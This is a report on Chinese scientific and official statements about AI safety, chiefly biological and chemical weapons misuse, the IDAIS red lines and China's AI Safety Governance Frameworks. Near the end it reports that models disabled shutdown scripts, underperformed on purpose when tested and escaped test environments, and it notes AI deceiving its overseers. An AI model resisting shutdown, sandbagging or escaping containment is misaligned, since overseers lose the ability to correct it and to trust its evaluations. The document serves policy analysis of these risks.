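# Chinese statements on AI safety and the prospects for agreements on biological and chemical misuse

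## Who speaks about AI safety in China, and what biological and chemical misuse means

Chinese leaders, state bodies, scientists and companies have described the dangers of artificial intelligence and proposed ways to limit them in speeches, policy documents, technical standards, research papers and open letters. A small group of scientists began warning of catastrophic risks in the late 2010s, and the number of statements on AI safety has grown quickly since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Some concern loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Others concern biological and chemical misuse, in which a person, group or state uses AI to help make, obtain or spread a biological or chemical weapon.

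Western governments and AI companies worry about the same misuse. Whether China and Western countries could agree to restrict it depends partly on what Chinese speakers mean and whom they speak for. A professor's warning, a clause in a technical standard and a sentence from President Xi Jinping carry very different authority, and an English translation can hide what kind of danger the speaker had in mind.

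### The word anquan

Mandarin uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that reports on Chinese AI safety in English, explains the English distinction in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Safety means protecting people from harm by AI systems, whether through accidents or misuse, and security means protecting AI systems from attack. Chinese officials use *anquan* for both and for much else. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that the word also covers "content security", which includes censoring politically sensitive material.

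A translator who picks one English word is therefore judging what the speaker meant. For years, senior leaders of the Chinese Communist Party have called for AI that is anquan, reliable and controllable. If anquan is translated as "safe", it sounds as if they fear that AI might escape human control. Sheehan concluded from the context that they meant national security and China's sovereign control over the technology.

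Readers who know China's censorship rules can err the other way and mistake a broader safety measure for a content measure. In July 2024 the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI anquan. Sheehan thought this was not another content measure, because the drafters had put the line near food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, and had dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Party officials then made the meaning less clear with an explainer that mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations".

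The same difficulty affects company promises. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI anquan that included testing their models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took it as a sign that Chinese and foreign developers largely agree on safeguards against catastrophe. Alex Colville of the China Media Project urged caution in 2025, noting that ten of the firms had also contributed to a national standard on generative AI that lists violations of "core socialist values" first among 31 risks. We therefore cannot tell from the word anquan alone which dangers the firms had in mind, though Colville's evidence does not show that they ignore weapons risks. Official usage remains broad. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports on a state-led set of tests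 for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that models sometimes produce.

Biological and chemical misuse falls under both "safety" and "security", and Concordia AI counts it under both. This makes it easier to recognise than most topics. A text's subject is much clearer when it names pathogens, toxins or CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons than when it makes a general promise of anquan, which can mean either safety or security.

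### The speakers and their standing

Every Chinese state institution ultimately answers to the Party centre, so the statements with the most political weight come from Xi and the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* treats the Politburo's study sessions on selected subjects as important signals of priorities. In April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018.

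Below the leadership, Chinese ministries have different priorities for AI. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) groups the Ministry of State Security (the civilian intelligence service) and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as favoring control over information, data and social order. It groups the National Development and Reform Commission (which plans the economy) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as favoring rapid AI development. In practice, the division between the two groups is less clear. People who worry mainly about the most advanced models appear to have far less authority than either group.

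The CAC is the most important body for a company that wants to release a model. It is a Party organ and the country's main online censor, and it must review generative AI products before companies can offer them to the public. Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, judged that if China ever blocked a model over safety concerns, the CAC would probably do it. The CAC also supervises TC260, a committee of the national standards body, which issues the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's non-binding official guide to AI risks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has used updates to that guide to keep its influence without rushing out new binding law.

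The foreign ministry speaks to other governments and the foreign press, and its remarks are a poor guide to how Chinese specialists assess a risk. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called in an essay for slower development of advanced AI and tighter controls on chip exports to China. A ministry spokesperson dismissed it as "fearmongering". Zhuang and Sheehan (2026) found in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* that the official replies were overwhelmingly about how Amodei talked about China. Much of the wider Chinese policy community was sceptical of a slowdown but had not rejected it.

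Several state-backed bodies do technical work:

- **CAICT**, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank within the industry ministry. It has evaluated AI systems since 2018 and leads an industry alliance, which probably gives it considerable influence over companies.
- **Shanghai AI Laboratory** is a government-backed research institute that carries out much of China's testing for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause mass harm if someone misused them or nobody controlled them.
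- **The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence** builds large models with money from the city and the science ministry. In safety it matters more as a host of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists.

The best-known individual voices come from universities, especially Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua's include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour; Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet; and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. Sheehan argued that senior academics in China have more say in policy than their American peers, because they sit on the government's advisory bodies and Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate. Companies have reason to stay quiet because, as Lee pointed out, a developer's most immediate worry is usually breaking regulations on politically sensitive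 output, which can put its business at risk.

In February 2025 several of these institutions began to appear abroad under one name, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its representatives present it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up from late 2023 to test advanced models. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA did no testing itself, although some of its members did. Its main job was to represent China in international discussions. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but the exact relationship was unclear, and Singer and colleagues suspected that the government mostly wanted to be included in those discussions. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes CnAISDA more harshly, as a loose network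 with no secretariat or executive body. Its Chinese name does mean "network", as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* records that the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned of CBRN misuse at CnAISDA's plenary in July 2025. The warning therefore carried that person's considerable standing but did not commit the Chinese government.

Foreigners get much of what they know about these people and bodies from Concordia AI's English summaries. Concordia AI has briefed the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, among others. Elmgren and Guest found the institutions they describe by working through its publications. Concordia AI also takes part in the field it covers. It hosts its own safety forum in Shanghai, and in 2024 it joined CAICT in collecting examples of good practice from developers.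 This is no reason to distrust its summaries, but two foreign accounts that agree may both rely on Concordia AI, in which case they count as one piece of evidence.

### How much weight a statement carries

The form of a statement matters as much as the speaker. The table sets out the main forms.

| Form | Usual source | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rule | CAC, often with ministries | Companies must comply, and the CAC can keep a product off the market |
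| National standard | TC260 | Guides the CAC's review of models; enforcement of the stricter parts is uncertain |
| Framework or guidance | TC260, ministries | Voluntary; shows which risks officials recognise |
| Leader's speech or Party decision | Xi, Politburo, Party meetings | Tells ministries what to work on, usually without detail |
| Expert view | Professors, laboratory heads | No obligation; may influence officials |
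| Open letter | Individual signatories | Expresses the signatories' position and does not bind the state |

A national standard carries more authority than technical guidance, and TC260 has treated AI's long-term risks differently in the two. In February 2024 it published technical guidance on testing generative AI, an early draft of which had named biological weapons production among AI's "long-term risks". The guidance encouraged companies to consider such risks but prescribed no tests for them. That May, TC260 released a draft national standard on the same subject, and Elmgren and Guest found that the language on long-term risks had been removed. The final versions of China's first national standards on AI security still concentrated on current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, the American translators of the finished standard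 thought it unclear how far its stricter measures could be enforced, given the cutthroat competition among Chinese developers.

Leaders' speeches have the opposite weakness, because they are highly authoritative but imprecise. Xi has repeatedly called for AI to remain under human control, and Lee asked in response whose control Xi meant.

Expert statements need more careful interpretation because the speakers work within political limits. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes these limits. Prudent experts do not publicly contradict Party guidelines, and a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message because they were told to. But until the top leadership has settled its view, experts have considerable leeway to comment on their own fields, and what they choose to say is some indication of what they think.

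Logogram considers it unlikely that the warnings are a performance for foreigners, as some foreign readers suspect, since most of the statements it examined were in Chinese and many came from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences. Vanity is a more plausible motive in some cases, since a scientist may want to be counted among the world's far-sighted technical thinkers. Logogram finds this more likely when a person's engagement with the subject is recent and thin. A long record in Chinese, backed by research, is therefore better evidence of conviction than a signature on an English-language letter.

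Experts' conviction about AI safety doesn't show how much they influence policy, and accounts of that influence differ. Sheehan wrote in 2024 that academics have a strong voice in policy, while their more recent debates have had limited effect on policymaking, according to Geopolitechs. Both accounts can be right if experts shape the language of speeches and voluntary frameworks more than the content of binding rules. The passage missing from TC260's draft standard offers some support for this explanation, though it is only one case.

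### Biological and chemical misuse

Two treaties already ban biological and chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids the means of delivering them as weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and requires them to destroy any they have.

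AI could help someone break those bans by giving advice. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, can gather scattered information, explain it at the user's level and help when laboratory work goes wrong, which once required an experienced colleague. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. China was among the countries that nominated experts to advise on the report.

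AI could also help with design. A biological AI model learns from data such as protein or DNA sequences, and can predict how molecules behave or propose new ones. Researchers have used one to generate a significantly modified virus that infects bacteria, not people. Comparable tools exist in chemistry. Most of this work is for medicine, but the ability to design a useful protein is hard to separate from the ability to design a harmful one. General-purpose models can now operate some of these specialist tools for a user, so people can increasingly get advice and design help from the same model. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much this helps a novice.

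Researchers usually measure the danger by uplift, which is how much more a person can do towards a harmful goal with an AI model than with other available tools. A model that recites a textbook may score well in an exam but provide no uplift, because the textbook was already available. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people perform a task with a model and with, say, only the internet. They cannot safely use the real harmful task, and publishing the results might breach national security law or the two conventions. They often use harmless tasks that require similar skills instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

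The results so far are mixed. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they had few participants and used now-outdated models. A more recent study found that models without safeguards against giving dangerous help provided substantial assistance on such substitute tasks. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added such safeguards to new models as a precaution. Researchers have studied chemical risks less than biological ones, so there is even less evidence on chemical weapons.

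Even with good advice, a would-be attacker must still obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. Designs from a biological AI model also often fail when someone makes and tests them. Some experts think these obstacles remain serious for novices. They are presumably lower for a trained scientist or a state programme, and specialists disagree about whether AI mainly helps new people attempt attacks or makes skilled ones faster. Governments can also intervene at the physical steps without relying on AI developers, for example by having companies that make DNA to order check what their customers request.

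## What Chinese scientists have said

In 2021 Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University who also directs a major AI laboratory, his colleague Huang Tiejun and five others wrote one of the earliest substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, and it dealt with loss of control, not weapons. Sheehan treats it as an early sign of concern among China's scientific elite. The seven authors saw three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and a machine "consciousness" that nobody can control. This list was close to the one Western safety researchers were using. Logogram found the paper muddled, because the authors proposed evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AI human values and a paragraph later called this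 extremely difficult.

Since 2023, leading Chinese scientists have set out their position mainly in joint statements with foreign colleagues. These statements contain their clearest warnings about biological and chemical misuse.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Four scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. At each meeting, scientists and governance experts spend a few days discussing extreme risks and then draft a statement for participants to sign. The IDAIS organisers say the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, takes no money from AI companies.

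The table lists the signatories who worked at Chinese institutions. Its entries for the first four meetings come mainly from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | Signatories from Chinese institutions |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Four: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Hongjiang of the Beijing Academy of AI |
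| Beijing, March 2024 | Thirteen: the same four, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, two other researchers, and one person each from Zhipu AI, ByteDance, RealAI and AsiaInfo |
| Venice, September 2024 | Eleven or twelve: Yao, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, and six others from universities, state-backed laboratories and Zhipu AI |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Fifteen: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, six other researchers, two CAICT staff, the heads of RealAI and Concordia AI, and a co-founder of StepFun |
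| London, April 2026 | Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, among others |

The number for Venice is uncertain because the organisers' pages are inconsistent about whether Zhang Ya-Qin signed. He did attend; Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), which he founded, reported it at the time.

**Oxford.** The first group met shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit. More than 20 people attended, but only some signed the statement, according to Tsinghua AIR. CHAI, Russell's research centre, published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories mentioned weapons in half a sentence, warning that AI "may soon be capable enough to help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction". They added that users could easily get around developers' safety filters.

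Their demands covered all kinds of extreme risk. They wanted governments to make developers register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and modified versions, and to require independent audits of leading developers. They wanted companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also called for red lines and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, but did not yet say where the lines should be.

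Five months later, in Beijing, the group proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Four concerned AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, carries out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceives the people responsible for it. The fifth is that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or help them "violate the biological or chemical weapons convention".

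The word "substantially" makes this a limit on uplift, but the signatories did not say how much help would be substantial. They also did not say whether "actors" includes governments, even though governments are the parties to both conventions. They recognised that someone would have to turn the red lines into workable tests, and they put the burden of proof on developers.

The red line on deception also applies to weapons, because it covers AI that consistently misleads its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines. A model that hid its knowledge of pathogens during testing would cross this line.

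To enforce the red lines, the signatories proposed allowing countries access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard. They presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day. The organisers' press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it does not name them or record any commitment. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'* quotes Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who signed, as finding "remarkable agreement" at the meeting. The agreement is encouraging, although everyone there had accepted an invitation to discuss extreme risks.

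**Venice.** The third statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), was mostly about institutions. The signatories wanted national safety authorities to agree on emergency plans and on "tripwires", signs of danger that would trigger a response. They wanted developers of the most capable models to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that a system is safe. They also asked governments and philanthropists to fund research into ways to check claims made by developers and, eventually, by other countries.

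The signatories mentioned malicious use only in general terms. The weapons red line still applied indirectly, because developers would have to show that their systems did not cross lines such as those agreed in Beijing. The signatories also asked governments to keep safety separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities. This matters for any agreement on misuse because the signatories were assuming that rivals can cooperate on safety while competing on capabilities.

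The fourth meeting, in Shanghai, focused on deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They asked for mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that an international body could help verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. The organisers' account of the meeting covers deception and loss of control but does not mention weapons.

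Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, attended the event, and his laboratory was a partner in it. Neither he nor Zeng Yi is on the list of signatories, but this does not show that either man disagreed, since attendees do not always sign.

**London.** In April 2026 the group addressed misuse again, in much more detail. The signatories asked governments to recognise a "common threat" from the spread of AI capabilities for cyberattacks and biological misuse, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate the response. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed.

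Tsinghua AIR published the full argument in both languages. The signatories said that AI increases the danger from attackers outside government by allowing less skilled people to cause harm and by increasing the harm that skilled people can cause. They thought this was already happening with cyberattacks and would follow more slowly in biology. They warned that AI might soon help people design pathogens more dangerous than any in nature. They cited controlled studies in which AI helped people write virology protocols substantially more than the internet alone did.

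Their biological proposals were far more specific than anything in the earlier statements:

- Developers should limit the most dangerous biological capabilities and datasets to verified users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, until wider defences improve.
- Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, should remove high-risk biological material from the training data. The signatories thought this could slow the spread of dangerous knowledge but would not work as a lasting solution on its own.
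- Leading AI countries should build their own capacity to test how much help models give to experts and to novices.
- Authorities should get early access to potentially dangerous systems, under graded oversight similar to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens.
- Governments should coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids.

The signatories asked for a binding "legal compact" on testing and delayed release only for cyber capabilities, not for biology. They also did not mention chemical weapons, so the Beijing red line remains the clearest reference to them in the series. The London statement is nevertheless the best evidence that prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on specific restrictions for biology, including on open-weight models.

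### What the leading figures say for themselves

In their own speeches and interviews, the best-known Chinese participants talk mostly about loss of control. Many of their remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns against building superintelligence. MIRI collected them to show that China is willing to cooperate. Its own main concern is loss of control, so the selection may make that subject look more dominant than it is.

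In June 2025, **Andrew Yao** warned that large models would start deceiving people when they were clever enough, and he urged others to take existential risks seriously. He signed the Oxford, Beijing and London statements, which warn about weapons, but none of his individual remarks in MIRI's collection is about biology or chemistry.

**Zeng Yi** has made the most developed argument about extinction. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said that people had not yet given a superintelligent system any practical reason to protect them, and that finding one might take decades. In a March 2024 interview, he suggested that a much more intelligent system might see humans as humans see ants. In April 2026, he said in a discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had "a practical way to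 keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophe.

This argument does not depend on anyone having bad intentions, so measures against terrorists would do little to address it. Zeng has also supported action against misuse, first by signing the Beijing red lines and later by co-leading an expert report for the World Internet Conference.

**Xue Lan**, a scholar of public policy, is concerned with how governments organise their response. In the discussion with Sanders, he said that the many regional and bilateral agreements on AI were "fragmented and not as effective as they should be". This criticism applies to misuse as much as to loss of control. He supported a specific limit on weapons in the Beijing statement.

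**Zhang Ya-Qin**, a former president of the technology company Baidu, said at the Oxford meeting that governments and companies must "invest heavily in frontier AI safety research and engineering". He has signed the statements that mention weapons, and his institute published the London text, including its detailed proposals on biological misuse, in Chinese.

**Zhou Bowen**, who heads a laboratory, argues that safety should improve as fast as capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because equal progress would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. He also wants developers to build safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished model. Logogram doubts that his laboratory has achieved this, since its main example, a model called SafeWork-R1, was not obviously trained differently from other leading models.

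Zhou now also has an official role. In March 2026 he chaired the first meeting of a group whose vice-chairs include officials from CAICT and from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. He called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, and suggested that countries explore recognising each other's evaluation results. These remarks concern advanced AI risks in general, though his laboratory tests models for dangerous capabilities.

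Other senior scientists show the same emphasis. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July, he warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, Concordia AI reported from the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Some of the more direct Chinese writing on AI-enabled bioterrorism comes from scholars outside computer science, such as Xiao Xi, who studies international relations.

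Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin have therefore supported limits on biological or chemical misuse mostly by signing or leading collective documents. That support is real, but a scientist can accept one clause in a long statement without giving it much thought. We know less about how strongly they would argue for such limits if the limits seriously hindered Chinese research.

### The World Internet Conference report

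Zeng Yi co-led *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, for an expert committee of the World Internet Conference. About 40 experts contributed text or comments, including people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a smaller number from foreign institutions. The contributors came from a broader section of Chinese industry than the signatories of the IDAIS statements.

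The report discusses CBRN misuse alongside loss of control and autonomous weapons in its section on major global risks. Zeng and colleagues observe that only a few countries have joined efforts to develop common tests for these dangers. They recommend requirements for using AI in "nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile applications", and better tracing of what people ultimately use AI for. They also want countries to be able to act together quickly if a catastrophic risk appears, by suspending hazardous research, restricting flows of money and technology, or halting a system's deployment.

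They do not explain what the requirements on biological and chemical uses would be, or how anyone would trace those uses. Their separate section on malicious use gives examples such as deepfake fraud, election interference and invasion of privacy, but does not mention weapons. The appendix cites the BWC and CWC, but as models of cooperation for dealing with "potential AI runaway risks", meaning loss of control.

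The report carries some extra weight because the CAC, China's main AI regulator, organises the World Internet Conference. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* suggests that the report could influence the regulator's thinking. But Concordia AI also found that the official summaries of the conference's 2025 opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. The report is therefore better evidence of what experts could agree on at an official event than of what political leaders there cared about.

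### Scientists who doubt or play down extreme risk

Some senior scientists have put more weight on present harms or doubted that slowing AI development is the right response. In a 2022 speech, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI research in China, dismissed the danger of people using AI to create weapons. He thought deepfake fraud was already a significant problem, and he worried about how poorly people controlled even the simple systems of the time. According to Logogram, which also describes the speech, Zhang later warned that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves.

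Zhang dismissed weapons misuse before ChatGPT was released and before most of the uplift studies that the London signatories relied on, so his dismissal is weak evidence of what he would think now. But it shows that a leading scientist could take AI risks seriously for years without counting weapons among them. Zhang also has a commercial interest in safety, as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products.

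Huang Tiejun accepts that advanced AI may be dangerous, but his support for slowing it down has become less clear. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models. In a 2025 interview he said that the better response was to speed up work on defences, which he compared to building a stronger shield instead of blunting the spear. For biological misuse, that approach would favour vaccines, disease surveillance and DNA screening over limits on models, whereas the London signatories wanted both defences and limits.

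Huang has also called for as much investment in managing risks as in development, but doubted that it would happen. Logogram points out that the Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has produced little safety research. Huang is hopeful about the long term and has described AGI as a future guardian of human civilisation.

An institution's priorities can also differ from the statements its staff sign. CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025, four months after two of its staff signed the Shanghai statement. The report ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because the harm, though it would be very severe, is unlikely soon. Concordia AI was surprised that the report did not discuss CBRN misuse, since CAICT's president had publicly stressed the importance of that issue.

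CAICT's method helps explain the ranking. CAICT considers how severe and likely a harm is and how mature the technology is, and gives the highest priority to serious harms that current systems already cause. This is a reasonable way to spend a limited budget. It will tend to rank problems such as malicious code, which CAICT can already measure in today's models, above a biological attack that has not happened.

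### How representative the signatories are

The same few people appear repeatedly in this record. Yao has signed all five IDAIS statements, and Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed three in a row. Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi also help lead CnAISDA, the body that presents itself abroad as China's AI safety institute. The five statements therefore overlap too much to count as independent signs of Chinese opinion. The head of Concordia AI, whose newsletters are an important source on these scientists, is another signatory.

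The lists for the first four meetings include people from several AI companies, but nobody from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Huawei. People from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent did contribute to the World Internet Conference report.

Good surveys of AI researchers in China are lacking, though they would be the best way to find out how typical the signatories are. The nearest substitute is the Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, which reports the answers of 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Eighty percent agreed or strongly agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society.

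When the researchers asked about the most likely causes of human extinction, the students put misaligned AI (AI that pursues the wrong goals) last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. That suggests they did not share Zeng Yi's main fear. The result is weaker evidence of their views on biological misuse, since a student worried about an AI-designed virus could reasonably have chosen pandemics. The students were more sympathetic to the signatories' call for cooperation. About 61% thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States worked together, while about 26% thought it would be safe regardless.

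The signatories may be unusual among AI researchers anywhere. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a survey of the field in general, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Others may also have been worried about it, since the figure counts only those who put it first. Still, it would be wrong to contrast a small group of outspoken Chinese scientists with a worried Western majority.

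Chinese scientists are also publishing more papers on frontier AI safety, meaning the safety of the most advanced general-purpose models. Concordia AI counted 57 in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Concordia AI reported in *The State of AI Safety in China* that the average two years before the latest count was nearly 15 a month. The number of key research groups it identified grew from 11 to 28 over roughly the same period.

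This growth is rapid, but single months can be unusual, and a count of papers does not show whether safety is taking up a larger share of Chinese AI research or growing along with the field. Twenty of the 28 groups are at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory helped write about one paper in ten. Researchers outside established institutions have "basically no money", according to Nick Corvino, a writer quoted by EconoTimes, so few people can work on the subject independently.

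The totals also cover many subjects besides weapons. Concordia AI noted growing work on biological and chemical misuse as early as 2024, and its *AI Safety in China #23* lists Chinese papers on making protein models safer and on removing harmful knowledge from AI systems. It does not give a separate monthly count for papers on biological and chemical misuse, so we cannot tell how much of the growth they account for.

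## What the Chinese government has published

Scientists who sign warnings about AI and weapons speak only for themselves. The official text closest to their concerns is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 has issued every September since 2024. TC260 addressed biological and chemical weapons in the first version, six months after participants in the Beijing dialogue proposed a red line on them. More senior parts of the Chinese state have said much less on the subject, even when a reporter asked directly.

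### The three AI Safety Governance Frameworks

Much of China's AI policy community helps TC260 draft the framework. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that contributors to version 2.0 included Alibaba, Huawei and leading universities and laboratories. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

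Companies do not have to follow the framework, but regulators can measure a company's conduct against it, according to Wen Yuheng, a law scholar interviewed in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). TC260 also turns parts of the framework into technical standards. Four months after version 1.0, it published a draft list of the standards needed to implement the framework, and some of the listed standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect within nine months of that draft. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

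The table compares the three versions.

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN misuse | AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make and use weapons | Extremists or terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI systems | The preface and opening principles do not name weapons |
| Loss of control | A future risk, listed under ethics | Humans must keep the final decision | Models have already deceived testers and resisted shutdown |
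| Open models | Flaws in a base model pass to models built on it | Criminals could more easily train "malicious models" | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
| Catastrophic risk | The opening principles do not mention it | Longer passages on weapons and loss of control | A call for agreed norms on catastrophic risks |
| Main remedies | Exclude weapons data from training, trace end use, register powerful systems | Exclude weapons data, build in emergency stops, assess open models more closely | Monitoring, early warning and emergency response; measures matched to the level of risk |

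TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) discusses weapons under the misuse of dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses. It warns that AI could pose serious risks by "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" who want to make, obtain or use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Many Western developers also test for this kind of uplift to novices.

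TC260 proposed that developers keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training, remove functions that users might abuse, and get better at tracing what people end up using a system for. It also proposed that authorities register systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity. Yao and the other signatories at Oxford had asked for a similar register a year earlier.

These remedies would work better for some kinds of model than others. A developer can filter training data however it plans to release a model, but it can trace end use only while it runs the model for its users, because nobody can monitor what people do with copies on their own computers.

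In version 2.0, TC260 explained more fully how the danger might arise. It warned that AI could bring a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for making these weapons. Here "loss of control" means that states can no longer keep weapons knowledge from people who would misuse it, not that an AI system escapes its operators. TC260 reasoned that models are trained on very broad data, which may include the basics of such weapons, and that some systems can also look up documents while answering. China Daily quoted its conclusion that these abilities "could be exploited by extremists or terrorists to acquire relevant know-how". TC260 added that this would undermine existing arms control regimes.

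Sheehan and Singer thought this was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. The remedy they quote, excluding sensitive data from training, was already in version 1.0. It addresses only half of the problem TC260 described, because a model that was not trained on a dangerous document may still retrieve one through a search tool.

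TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) shifts the focus to agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Its preface singles out automated cyberattacks, digital risks that spread into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee. The preface and opening principles do not mention biological or chemical weapons, and neither does state television's summary of the new priorities, CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

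This shows which dangers officials wanted the public to notice when they launched version 3.0. TC260 has not necessarily abandoned the subject of weapons, since version 1.0 also mentioned them only in its detailed lists of risks and remedies, not in its principles.

**Loss of control.** TC260's view of this risk has changed a great deal. Version 1.0 described a possible future in which AI acquires resources by itself, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize power from humans. The remedies listed under the same heading were general, such as emergency controls for AI in government and critical infrastructure. Version 2.0 added an appendix of principles that began with human control, and suggested "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.

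Version 3.0 describes what models have reportedly already done. It cites industry reports that some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, some deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and some broke out of an isolated test environment and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. These reports also matter for biological weapons, because a model that hides its abilities in tests could hide what it knows about pathogens.

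TC260 said little about open-weight models in version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer called version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from these models, but they found its proposed remedy unsatisfying because TC260 asked only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

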